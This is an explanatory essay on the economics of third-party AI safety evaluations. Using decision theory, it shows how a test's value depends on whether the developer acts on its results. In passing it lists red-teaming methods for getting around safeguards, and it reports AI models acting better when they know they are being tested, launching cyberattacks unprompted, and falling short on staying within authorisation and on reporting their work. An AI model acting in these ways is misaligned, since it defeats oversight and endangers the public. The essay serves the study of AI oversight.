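# The Economic Value of Third-Party AI Safety Evaluations When the Developer Decides on Deployment

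## What a third-party safety evaluation is and how a test acquires value

A third-party safety evaluation is a study of an AI model, or of the company that built it, by an outside organisation. This organisation, the evaluator, looks for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak precautions. The company, or developer, decides whether to deploy the model (release it for use) or hold it back. The public neither evaluates the model nor decides on its deployment, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that people outside the companies bear both the benefits and the risks of systems they have little ability to scrutinise.

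Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests how well models can carry out AI research on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Others are government institutes, academics or consulting firms. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

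Evaluations take money and scarce expert time. The standard view in decision theory is that a test is worth however much it improves the decision that follows it. This value is simple to work out when the party that runs the test also makes the decision, so that case comes first.

### Kinds of study and the decisions they inform

The most common kind of study is an automated test. The evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and scores its responses. Some tests measure ability, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for behavior such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. In a typical hacking task, the model is given code with a flaw and passes if it exploits the flaw to find a hidden piece of text and submits it.

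In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model's safeguards the way a malicious user would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists some methods in its report on third-party assessments: prompts that get around safety training, long conversations that gradually weaken the model's limits, and unusual notations for chemical compounds that a filter may not recognise. How much red-teaming finds depends heavily on who does it. The Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may surface only after release, when many more people are trying to get past the safeguards.

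A trial with human participants instead measures what people can do with the model's help. The evaluator recruits volunteers, gives some of them the model and the rest only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compares how well the two groups do at a task that bears on real harm. These trials are slow and expensive.

Finally, an evaluator can review the developer's own safety work by rerunning its tests, checking whether they measure what they are meant to, or tracing the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits that cover the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would have access to confidential records and staff. The proposal sorts these audits into four levels of assurance. At the top level, an auditor could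 rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge the two highest levels not yet feasible.

A result from any of these studies can inform several decisions. According to NPR, a developer that learns its model is very capable in a risky field may train it to refuse certain requests, and one that finds undesirable behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release. Developers often repeat a cycle of testing and fixing before they make a final choice. They may also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI based that decision on internal testing, according to Vanguard's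 *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). On the same day, the UK government's AI Security Institute published an outside study of GPT-6 Astra, a model already on the market, and reported that in simulations it launched cyberattacks unprompted at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models. That finding could still lead to new safeguards, but it came too late to inform the original release.

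Evaluators benefit from knowing which decision a study is for before they design it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about insiders, so the evaluator can leave out skills an insider already has, such as general programming or finding out about the target. That leaves the ability to move between machines in a network while running malicious code. The evaluator then fixes the level at which that ability counts as dangerous, for example when standard security software would probably miss the intrusion. Gekker and colleagues want the parties to agree on that level at the design stage, because a dispute after the results are in does much more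 damage.

### Prior, posterior and the two kinds of error

To put a value on a test, we have to simplify. Suppose that a model is either dangerous or safe, and that a test returns either a flag (danger found) or a clear result (no danger found). The *prior*, p, is the probability, before anyone knows the result, that the model is dangerous. The *posterior* is the same probability after the result is known.

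Two numbers describe the test. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags a model that is dangerous, so that 1 − s is the miss rate. Its *false alarm rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a model that is safe. Bayes' rule then yields the posteriors:

- after a flag: ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]
- after a clear result: p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Both errors have common causes in AI testing. Gekker and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can discover new software flaws. If the flaw used in the test appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember the solution, and the evaluator may raise a false alarm by crediting it with a skill it lacks. If the evaluator cuts off internet access to stop the model looking up the answer, the test no longer resembles a real attack, where the attacker would be online, and the evaluator may miss a dangerous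 model. Misses also become more likely when a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a worry that several evaluators raised with NPR.

Nobody knows s and f precisely for most real evaluations. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. The calculations below assume both numbers are known, which favors the evaluator.

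### A running example

The following example is an invention, with round numbers in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Evaluator's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a safe model | 10 | 10 |
| Deploy a dangerous model | −200 | −40 |
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 |

In the example, both parties gain equally from a safe release. If the release is dangerous, the evaluator counts all the harm to the public, while the developer counts only the part it bears itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and the like. The example leaves out middle options, such as release with extra safeguards, and assumes that the two parties have the same prior.

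Each party has a *deployment threshold*, the highest probability of danger at which it still prefers deployment to holding back. If the probability of danger is p, the evaluator expects a payoff of 10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p from deployment and zero from holding back, so its threshold is 10/210, or about 4.8%. The developer expects 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p from deployment, so its threshold is 10/50, or 20%.

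Medicine has used the same approach for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. In the deployment decision, holding back an AI model corresponds to treating the patient.

In Case A the prior is 0.1, which lies between the two thresholds, so without a test the developer would deploy the model and the evaluator would prefer that it didn't. In Case B the prior is 0.3, and without a test both would hold the model back.

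### What the test is worth to a single decider

Now let the evaluator make the deployment decision itself. The *value of information* is the expected payoff with the test's result minus the expected payoff without it, before the cost of the test. In symbols, with r for the result and a for the action,

value of information = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[payoff of a | r] − maxₐ E[payoff of a]

The first term is the average payoff from taking the best action for each possible result, weighted by the probability of each result. The second is the payoff of the best single action the decider could choose without seeing the result.

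In Case A, deploying without a test has an expected payoff of 9 − 20 = −11 for the evaluator, so the evaluator holds the model back and gets 0. With a test that has s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 47%, and the evaluator still holds the model back. A clear result lowers the probability to about 2.4%, which is under the 4.8% threshold, so the evaluator deploys.

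Of a thousand such models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The test clears 810 of the safe ones and mistakenly clears 20 of the dangerous ones. Deploying all 830 brings in 8,100 and costs 4,000. Averaged over the thousand models, the net gain is 8.1 − 4 = 4.1 per model, compared with 0 without the test, so the evaluator should be willing to pay up to 4.1 to test each model.

A perfect test would clear all 900 safe models and no dangerous ones, and would be worth 9. Health economists call this the expected value of perfect information, and the value of a particular imperfect study the expected value of sample information; *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines both. The expected value of perfect information is useful because one can compute it before designing any study, and no study of the same question can be worth more. The imperfect test is worth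 4.9 less than the perfect one, with missed dangers accounting for 4 of the difference and false alarms for 0.9.

### Why a test that changes no action is worth nothing

In Case B, the test and the evaluator are the same, but the prior probability of danger is 0.3. A flag raises that probability to 77%, and a clear result lowers it to 8.7%. The evaluator learns a good deal from either result, but even 8.7% is above the 4.8% threshold, so the evaluator holds the model back regardless. Its payoff is 0 with or without the test, so the value of information is zero.

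De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has positive value if and only if, with some positive probability, it makes an action that was optimal beforehand no longer optimal. Posterior probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, average to the prior, so a decision-maker who takes the same action after every result has the same expected payoff as without the information, however far individual results move the probability.

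A test is worth having only when the prior falls within a certain range. With s = 0.8, f = 0.1 and the evaluator's payoffs, that range is about 0.6% to 18.4%. Below it, the evaluator would deploy even after a flag, and above it, the evaluator would hold back even after a clear result, as in Case B. Doctors call these limits the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives them from a test's two error rates in the same way. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that even a negative result would leave the probability above the level for treatment, and it recommends treating the patient without testing.

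Within the range, the test is worth most when the decider is indifferent between deploying and holding back. For the evaluator, this happens at a prior of 4.8%, where the test is worth about 6.7 to it, compared with 4.1 at a prior of 10%. De Lara and Gossner show that this is typical when the choices are few and distinct, because weak evidence can break a tie but not overturn a firm preference.

An evaluation can have value even when the release goes ahead as planned, because "action" covers more than the release. For example, a flag might lead the developer to add a filter, or a published result might lead an insurer to raise a premium or a hospital to choose another product. A report that changes nobody's actions has no value in this sense, however good the science in it.

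### Blackwell's theorem

In the single-decider calculations, the value of the test was sometimes zero and never negative. *The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Skyrms, gives a short proof that it can never be negative, crediting the proof to I. J. Good in 1967 and tracing its outline to unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. A decider with a test picks the best action for each result and then averages the payoffs, while a decider without one has to pick a single action and average its payoff over all the cases. The decider with the test can always ignore the result and take that same single action, so having the test can never be worse in expectation.

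David Blackwell extended the point from comparing a test with no test to comparing a better test with a worse one. In his sense, one test is more informative than another if one could produce the second test's results by adding random noise to the first's, without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Suppose that coin tosses replace one in five of the results in the running example. Sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.74, the false alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and in Case A the test's value to the evaluator as decider falls from 4.1 to about 2.2. Blackwell's theorem is that the more informative test is worth at least as much to every decider who chooses well, whatever their prior and payoffs. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that when the world has only two possible states, such as safe and dangerous, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error.

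Many pairs of tests have no ranking of this kind, because which test is better depends on who uses it. Suppose a second test catches more dangerous models than the original (s = 0.95) but also raises more false alarms (f = 0.3). In Case A, a decider with the evaluator's payoffs prefers the second test, which is worth 5.3 to them, compared with 4.1 for the original. A decider with the developer's payoffs prefers the original, which is worth 2.3 to them, compared with 1.1 for the second test. This decider loses less from a miss, so false alarms matter relatively more to them.

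The guarantee against loss holds only under certain conditions, which Skyrms lists. Running the test must not alter the thing being tested, as happens in an Abbott and Costello film he recalls, where Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The decider must also update correctly on the result and then choose the best action, and must be certain of doing both. Skyrms's counterexample is a "compulsive loser" who reads the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option.

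Even an ordinary mistake in reasoning can make accurate, free information harmful to the person who receives it. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, describes a driver who sees a truck in the next lane brake and takes the chance to change lanes, without asking why the truck braked. Another car, hidden behind the truck, may be cutting in. In Xu's numerical version, this driver does slightly worse, on average, than one who never looked at the truck and stayed in their lane.

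Nearly all of the standard theory of experimental design assumes that the party running a test also acts on the results, as Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) show in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*. For third-party evaluation, this is the theory's most important condition, and it is easy to overlook. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that better data will not harm the experimenter, but Iqbal and Rainforth note that this depends on someone choosing the best action for every posterior, judged by the experimenter's own beliefs and payoffs. When somebody else follows a different rule, the guarantee no longer applies. In one of their examples, a drug company runs a trial and a regulator decides what to do with the results. An AI evaluator is in the drug company's position because it produces the evidence, while a developer decides using its own threshold.

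## What a test is worth when someone else decides

When the developer controls deployment, the single-decider formula misprices the evaluator's test. The correct formula keeps the evaluator's beliefs and payoffs but uses the developer's actions. Write x for the test result, d(x) for what the developer does after seeing x, and d₀ for what it does without a test. Then

value to the evaluator = Σₓ P(x) · E[evaluator's payoff from d(x) | x] − E[evaluator's payoff from d₀]

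The function d is the developer's *decision rule*. Neither term contains a maximum, because the evaluator doesn't choose the action. The evaluator still has to subtract the cost of the test from the total. To use the formula, the evaluator needs to know what the developer would do without a test and what it will do after each result. Both can matter as much as the test's accuracy.

### Case A with the developer in charge

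In Case A, the developer deploys the model if it is untested, which gives the evaluator an expected payoff of −11. With the same test as before (s = 0.8, f = 0.1), the posterior is 47% after a flag and 2.4% after a clear result. The developer's threshold is 20%, so it holds the model back after a flag and deploys it after a clear result. The evaluator would make the same choices, so its expected payoff with the test is 4.1. The test is worth 4.1 − (−11) = 15.1 to the evaluator.

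The same test was worth only 4.1 to the evaluator when the evaluator made the decision. An evaluator in charge would hold back every untested model, so the test's only benefit was that some of the safe ones could be released. The test is worth more to the evaluator when the developer decides, because the developer would release every untested model and testing prevents the release of most of the dangerous ones.

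Among a thousand such models, flags stop 80 dangerous releases and 90 safe ones. The evaluator avoids a loss of 16,000 and gives up 900, a net gain of 15.1 per model. The developer gives up the same 900, but it bears only 40 of the harm from each dangerous release, so it avoids a loss of 3,200 and gains 2.3 per model. If the study costs 5 per model, the evaluator gains 10.1 per model by paying for it, while the developer would lose 2.7. At any price between 2.3 and 15.1, paying for the study benefits the evaluator but not the developer, so a developer that refuses to pay may not be making a mistake.

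### When the developer may ignore the result

The calculation so far assumes that a flag always stops the release. Suppose instead that the developer heeds the result with probability r and otherwise deploys regardless of the result. (From here on, r means this probability, not the test result as in the single-decider formula.) When the developer ignores the result, the evaluator's expected payoff is −11, the same as with no test. The value of the test is therefore 15.1r, and a study costing 5 is worth running only if r is above 5/15.1, or about one third. At r = 0.2, the evaluator spends 5 to gain about 3.

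Since the developer deploys after a clear result anyway, r is in effect the chance that a flag stops a release. An evaluator might try to estimate r from the share of past flags that the developer acted on, but that share can mislead. Of the 170 flags per thousand models, 80 are correct and 90 are false alarms. A developer might readily hold back minor models, which are mostly safe, but resist holding back its most capable ones. If it heeded 80% of the false alarms and only 20% of the correct flags, it would act on 88 of the 170 flags, a little over half. Heeding a correct flag saves the evaluator 200 and heeding a false alarm costs it 10, so the test would be worth only about 2.5 per model to the evaluator.

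Iqbal and Rainforth treat this kind of doubt as uncertainty about which rule the decider will follow. The experimenter can average over the plausible rules, which gives 15.1r in Case A, or plan for the worst one. The worst rule here is that the developer ignores every result, in which case no study is worth paying for. An evaluator with no idea what r is therefore has a weak case for spending anything.

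### Usage risk and incompatibility cost

The figure of 15.1 combines two gains, and a result from Iqbal and Rainforth separates them. They work with losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. The *usage risk* of an experiment is the experimenter's expected loss when someone else's rule picks the action. The *Bayes risk* is the loss the experimenter would expect from the same data if it picked the best action itself. The gap between them is the *incompatibility cost*:

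usage risk = Bayes risk + incompatibility cost

The evaluator's loss from leaving the decision to the developer cannot be negative, because no decision rule does better than the evaluator's own best action, judged by the evaluator's beliefs and payoffs. The loss is zero when the developer does what the evaluator would have done. It also depends on the data, so the same developer can cause a loss under one test but not another.

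In terms of payoffs, Case A looks like this:

| Evaluator's position in Case A | No test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff if the evaluator decides | 0 | 4.1 |
| Expected payoff if the developer decides | −11 | 4.1 |
| Incompatibility cost | 11 | 0 |

Better information accounts for 4.1 of the test's value, and removing the incompatibility cost accounts for the other 11. The two parties disagree only when the probability of danger lies between their thresholds. The prior lies in that range, but both posteriors lie outside it, so the test removes the disagreement without changing the developer's priorities.

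The split also explains why the test is worth nothing when the developer ignores every result. With the test, the evaluator could get 4.1 by acting on the result, but it gets −11, so its incompatibility cost rises from 11 to 15.1. This rise cancels the 4.1 gained from better information. The information part of a test's value is never negative, by Blackwell's theorem, but the incompatibility part can be, and a test that creates disagreement can leave the evaluator worse off than no test.

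An evaluator could design its study as if it were going to make the decision itself. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, compared with using the best design for the developer's actual rule, the evaluator then loses at most the incompatibility cost that remains under the design it chose. It loses nothing if both parties would act alike after every result, as they do in Case A, but in other settings the loss can be severe.

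### Gathering evidence to convince someone else

In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods and a consumer then decides whether to accept it. The batch has 16 zones. Each inspection tests eight units from one zone and destroys them, and the manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections. The manufacturer loses 1 if the consumer accepts a bad batch or rejects a good one, and each inspection adds 0.004 to its loss. Before any inspection, the manufacturer gives the batch a 60% chance of being good and the consumer gives it 40%. The consumer also suspects four zones in particular, and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good.

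Iqbal and Rainforth trained one inspection policy as if the manufacturer decided whether to accept each lot. The policy stopped inspecting once the manufacturer would have made up its mind, which happened before the fifteenth inspection on 73% of lots. The consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of lots, so the manufacturer had paid for inspections that changed almost nothing, and its average loss was 0.648. Without any inspections the loss would have been lower, at 0.6, because a consumer who sees no evidence rejects every lot, which is a mistake 60% of the time.

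A second policy, trained to account for the consumer's rule, cut the loss to 0.265. It made 96% of its first five inspections in the four zones that worried the consumer, compared with 15% for the manufacturer's policy, and it usually kept inspecting for longer. Requiring the manufacturer's policy to use all 30 inspections also reduced its loss, but only to 0.414, so targeting the consumer's doubts helped considerably more than just gathering more evidence.

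In another simulation, the experimenter screened 16 options, such as drug compounds, for a very cautious decision-maker. The policy designed around that caution produced slightly worse data from the experimenter's point of view, but it cut the incompatibility cost by two thirds.

In a 1991 paper, the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Nozer Singpurwalla asked how many units a manufacturer should test when the consumer has different beliefs and interests. As Iqbal and Rainforth describe the problem, the manufacturer has to collect enough evidence to persuade the consumer, however sure the manufacturer already is. In *Optimal Experimental Design for Another's Analysis* (1993), Etzioni and Kadane studied the case where one party designs an experiment and another, who has the same loss function but may have a different prior, analyses it. They worked out the best sample sizes and compared them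 with the designs that suit a single prior.

In the running example, the developer and the evaluator share a prior but have different payoffs. A difference in beliefs can produce the same result. Suppose the developer counts public harm exactly as the evaluator does, so its threshold is also 4.8%, but it believes the chance of danger is 2%, while the evaluator still believes it is 10%. Without a test, the developer deploys. A flag raises the developer's estimate to about 14%, which is above its threshold, so it holds the model back. Under the evaluator's beliefs, the test is again worth 15.1. An outside test can therefore be very valuable even when the developer cares as much about the public as the evaluator does and is only more optimistic.

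Iqbal and Rainforth's clinical-trial experiment is a more extreme case, because the experimenter would skip the trial if it could approve the therapy itself. The new therapy may help all patients, only those with a certain biomarker, or nobody. The experimenter's payoff is the benefit to patients if the regulator approves the therapy, minus the cost of the trial. The prior is so favourable that immediate approval has an expected payoff of €87.5 million, compared with €75.5 million for the best single-stage trial followed by the best decision.

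The regulator, however, approves only what passes a fixed statistical test. Without a trial there is no approval and the payoff is zero. The expected payoff is about €52 million for a single-stage trial planned around the regulator's test, and about €58 million for a two-stage trial that can stop or change course halfway. Iqbal and Rainforth tried two versions of the test, and planning a two-stage trial for the wrong version cost only about €0.2 million. The experimenter needed to know that the regulator would require a significance test, but knowing its exact form added little.

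When action depends on passing a fixed test, the usual advice to study a representative sample can be wrong. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) models small pilot trials in which statistical significance determines whether a treatment goes on to a larger trial. A pilot with a large budget does the most good if its participants resemble the target population, but one with a very small budget should recruit from a single subgroup. Noise dominates the results of a tiny pilot, so it needs the strongest signal it can get for the money. A large pilot measures precisely, and its remaining errors come from studying the wrong mix of people. An AI evaluator with little money might similarly do better to test one route to harm thoroughly than to sample many, if the developer acts only on clear-cut results. The model is about treatments, though, and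 would need adapting.

All of these results assume that the experimenter knows the decider's rule, or at least a set of plausible rules, well enough to simulate it. Iqbal and Rainforth warn that an experiment designed for one rule can perform poorly under another. In their clinical example, the regulator fixes its test in advance, but an AI developer may not have written down its threshold or may prefer to keep it private.

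### Imperfect implementation in health economics

Health economists met the same problem in valuing clinical trials. The standard method assumes that doctors will adopt the better treatment at once and for every eligible patient, which they seldom do. *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) sets out a two-by-two table much like the one for Case A. Information is either current or perfect, and so is implementation, the share of eligible patients who get the treatment. Without a separate effort to change practice, further research is worth only its "realizable" value, which is zero if doctors carry on as before and negative if the research moves them in the wrong direction.

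Fenwick and colleagues applied the table to cases that the UK's health guidance body had considered. The body had recommended orlistat, an obesity drug, but only about half of eligible patients were receiving it. Perfect information about the drug would have been worth up to £2 million, while getting it to every eligible patient would have been worth up to £6.8 million. The body had also advised against removing healthy wisdom teeth, but about 80% of the patients concerned still had them removed. More research on that question was worth practically nothing, while ending the practice was worth up to £5.7 million.

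Fenwick and colleagues criticise methods that credit research with the changes in practice it causes, because research is not necessarily a cost-effective way to change what doctors do. The same objection could be made against the figure of 15.1 in Case A, because 11 of it comes from changing what the developer does. If somebody could get the developer to hold back untested models, for instance through a contract, the evaluator's payoff would rise from −11 to 0 without any test. The test would then add only 4.1, and a study costing 5 would no longer be worth running. The objection is right where there is a cheaper way to influence the developer. An evaluator that can influence the developer only through evidence should still use 15.1, but it should have looked for another way first.

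Andronis and Barton (2015), in *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation*, calculated how much imperfect uptake can reduce a study's value. In their example, a trial of two chemotherapy combinations for lung cancer, with 450 patients on each, would be worth about £25 million if every eligible patient then received the better combination. After discussions with experts in commissioning cancer treatment, they assumed instead that the better combination's share would rise from 50% to 75% over five years, which reduced the trial's value to about £8 million. If the trial cost £10 million, it would lose about £2 million, although assuming full uptake would make it appear to gain £15 million.

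The adjusted figure depends heavily on how long the findings are assumed to stay useful. It almost triples if they last 20 years and falls by more than half if they last only two. Andronis and Barton accept that forecasts of uptake are guesses, but leaving uptake out is also a guess because it sets r at 1. Such adjustments are now common in the field. The scoping review *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* found 16 studies that use the approach of Fenwick and colleagues.

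The evaluator may be able to influence r. *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation* (2010), by Willan and Eckermann, drops the assumption that all future patients will receive the better treatment. As Andronis and Barton explain, it allows for the possibility that a larger trial increases uptake because its evidence is stronger. The same reasoning can justify a more expensive AI study. Suppose that in Case A a quick study costs 5 and the developer would heed it with probability 0.3. For 7, the evaluator could run the same test with much fuller documentation, which would raise r to 0.6 without changing the test's accuracy. After subtracting costs, the quick study loses about 0.5 and the more expensive one gains about 2.

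A single probability also doesn't account for timing. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) separates low uptake from slow or delayed uptake. An AI developer can respond late by withdrawing a model after release. Suppose that in Case A the developer withdraws flagged models after 40% of their expected time on the market, and that benefits and harms build up evenly over that time. The test then keeps 60% of its value, or about 9.1. If the harm is a single irreversible disaster, a late withdrawal may be worth nothing.

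### How deciders respond in practice

A firm that evaluates its own product provides some evidence on how AI companies respond to findings. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies a voice-and-video AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between late March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews, and new findings arrived about every two weeks. In those five months the company changed the agent's behaviour in production only three times, and no entry in its change log mentions an evaluation finding. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to an estimated 6.3% in early May, after a large update on 12 April. The failure rate had started to fall well before the next production update on 16 July.

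A low r could explain this, but so could other things. Zhang and Esposito point out that a company that bundles many fixes into a few releases would leave the same record. Engineers can also act on a finding without citing it, and the kinds of problem that became rarer were ones they had worked on. Reviewers also scored versions that the company had not yet released. Their average rating of one such version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, and the fault never reached production. It is unclear from the log whether the company reversed the change because of the reviewers' ratings or the engineers' own tests.

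Zhang and Esposito also prove a result about repairs that matches the earlier one about deployment. If a company cannot adjust its repairs to what an evaluation finds, because it has no spare engineers or has fixed its schedule in advance, the evaluation is worth nothing. They conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the repair budget. An outside evaluator would therefore do well to ask whether the developer has the staff and time to act on a flag before spending anything. Delay also makes the evidence less reliable. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, micro1 could no longer have told whether its agent had changed by as much as it did around the largest update. The estimate is rough, with a range of one to 21 weeks.

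Decision-makers may also seek too little evidence. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, asked online participants to judge whether job candidates had scored above a certain bar on a maths and science test, with a bonus for correct answers. Participants could buy up to five imperfect clues about each candidate for 5 cents each. Someone who weighed the odds correctly would always have bought at least three. The median number was two, and in nearly a quarter of cases participants bought none. Participants who chose how many clues to buy misjudged 25% of candidates, compared with 16% for a group that had to look at all five. Participants with the most biased first impressions were also more likely to buy none.

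AI companies have far more at stake than online participants and can hire experts, so the comparison is loose. If it holds at all, a developer might pay even less than the 2.3 that the test in Case A is worth to it, and the developers most confident in their models might test them least. The results for r are more encouraging, because people who would have bought too few clues still made better decisions when they had to look at all five. A developer that would never have commissioned a study may therefore still make good use of one that someone else paid for.

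## When a test result makes deployment worse

A developer can act on a test result in its own interest and still leave the evaluator worse off than if nobody had run the test. This happens in Case B, where the developer holds back an untested model and both parties get 0. With the usual test (s = 0.8, f = 0.1), the probability of danger is 77% after a flag, and the developer still holds the model back. After a clear result, the probability falls to about 8.7%. This is below the developer's threshold of 20%, so the developer deploys, but the risk is still too high for the evaluator.

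Of a thousand such models, 700 are safe and 300 are dangerous. The test clears 630 of the safe ones and 60 of the dangerous ones, and the developer deploys all 690. The evaluator gains 6,300 from the safe releases and loses 12,000 from the dangerous ones, so it loses an average of 5.7 per model tested, before paying for the study. The developer also gains 6,300 from the safe releases but bears only 2,400 of the harm, so it gains an average of 3.9 per model tested.

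The problem here is *false reassurance*, a clear result that leads to a deployment the evaluator would still oppose after seeing that result. It occurs even though the test is as accurate as it was in Case A, the evaluator reports the result honestly, and the developer updates correctly and takes the action that is best for itself. About 91% of the cleared models are safe.

The whole loss is incompatibility cost. Before the test, the two parties agreed to hold the model back, so this cost was zero. After a clear result they disagree, and it rises to 5.7. The test's information adds no value to offset this increase, because the evaluator would hold the model back after either result. An evaluator that knew this would want a much more accurate test, a prior agreement on what a clear result permits, or no test.

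### When more information can hurt

Iqbal and Rainforth work out when the guarantee in Blackwell's theorem, that a more informative test never hurts, also protects an experimenter who has to live with someone else's rule. Write b for the posterior and L(b) for the experimenter's expected loss when the other party acts on b. Their Proposition 2 states that more informative data never increase the experimenter's usage risk (its expected loss under that rule) if and only if L is concave, which means that for any two posteriors b₁ and b₂ and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

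L(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) ≥ λL(b₁) + (1 − λ)L(b₂)

On a graph, this means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above the curve. A test with two results replaces the prior with two posteriors that average to it. The expected loss without the test is the height of the curve at the prior. The expected loss with the test is the height, also at the prior, of the line joining the two posteriors. The test does harm if the line is above the curve at that point.

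In the running example, L(b) is 210b − 10 up to the developer's threshold of 20%, and zero beyond it.

| Probability of danger | Developer's action | Evaluator's loss under the developer's rule | Evaluator's loss if it decided itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Deploy | −10 | −10 |
| 4.8% | Deploy | 0 | 0 |
| 8.7% | Deploy | 8.3 | 0 |
| 20% | Deploy | 32 | 0 |
| 30% | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| 77% | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

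Between the two thresholds, the loss under the developer's rule climbs to 32, then drops to zero just past 20%, which no concave curve can do. At the prior of 30%, the curve is at zero, but the line from 8.3 (at a probability of 8.7%) to 0 (at 77%) is at 5.7, which is the evaluator's loss in Case B. The last column rises to zero and stays there, which is a concave shape, so an evaluator that made the decision itself would not incur this kind of loss from testing.

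One half of the proof uses the fact that the posterior from a less informative test is an average of the posteriors that a more informative test would have produced. When the loss is concave, the loss at that average is never lower than the average loss across the separate posteriors. For the other half, Iqbal and Rainforth construct two tests at any place where the line passes above the curve. One reports two results separately, and the other combines them. The test that separates them is more informative but has the higher expected loss.

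The same thing can happen with ordinary tests. Suppose coin tosses replace seven in ten of the results in Case B. A clear result then lowers the probability of danger only to about 22%, so the developer holds the model back and the evaluator loses nothing. Iqbal and Rainforth argue that the evaluator is not irrational to prefer this noisier test, because its beliefs and aims are the same and only the person acting has changed. They also prove that no measure of how much uncertainty a test removes can rank tests correctly for an experimenter in this position.

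The proposition assumes a finite number of possible states, a prior that rules none of them out, and a rule that depends on the data only through the experimenter's posterior. The running example would meet these conditions even if the developer's prior differed from the evaluator's, because with two states and an agreed test, the evaluator's posterior determines the developer's.

Iqbal and Rainforth show that a party that sees all the data and acts optimally on its own beliefs cannot expect to lose from an experiment, whatever the experimenter wanted. This result protects the developer, so an evaluator can expect developers to welcome some tests that work against the evaluator's interests.

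### Not knowing the developer's rule

Uncertainty about the other party's rule can restore the guarantee. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that the experimenter's loss can be concave when averaged over the possible rules, even if it is not concave under any single rule.

Suppose the evaluator doesn't know the developer's threshold and treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of deployment at a probability of danger b is then 1 − b, and the evaluator's average loss is (210b − 10)(1 − b). Because this function is concave, no test can hurt the evaluator on average. At a prior of 0.3, its expected loss is 37.1 without a test and about 15.9 with the usual test. The test helps because many of the thresholds the evaluator considers possible are high enough that the developer would have released the untested model.

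The guarantee can fail again if the evaluator knows slightly more about the developer's threshold. Suppose the evaluator is sure that the threshold lies between 10% and 30%. In Case B, a developer with any threshold in that range will hold back an untested model and deploy a cleared one, so the evaluator again loses 5.7. The result also requires the developer's rule to be unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, and a developer with private evidence about its own model may not meet that condition.

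### Would the developer have held the model back?

Case B depends on a developer that keeps an untested model off the market. AI companies do sometimes hold models back, even though their business is to release them. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it acted on bad results from its own tests, which is different from holding a model back because it hasn't been tested. The closest match to Case B would be an outside evaluator that arrives after internal tests have already produced worrying results.

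The release of GPT-5.6 followed the sequence in Case B more closely. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners because the US government had national security concerns. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran further tests, and commerce officials authorised a wide release, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. However, the caution came from the government. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) describes a month-long standoff between the two sides, which suggests that OpenAI would have deployed sooner on its own. There is also no evidence that a careful evaluator would have opposed the release.

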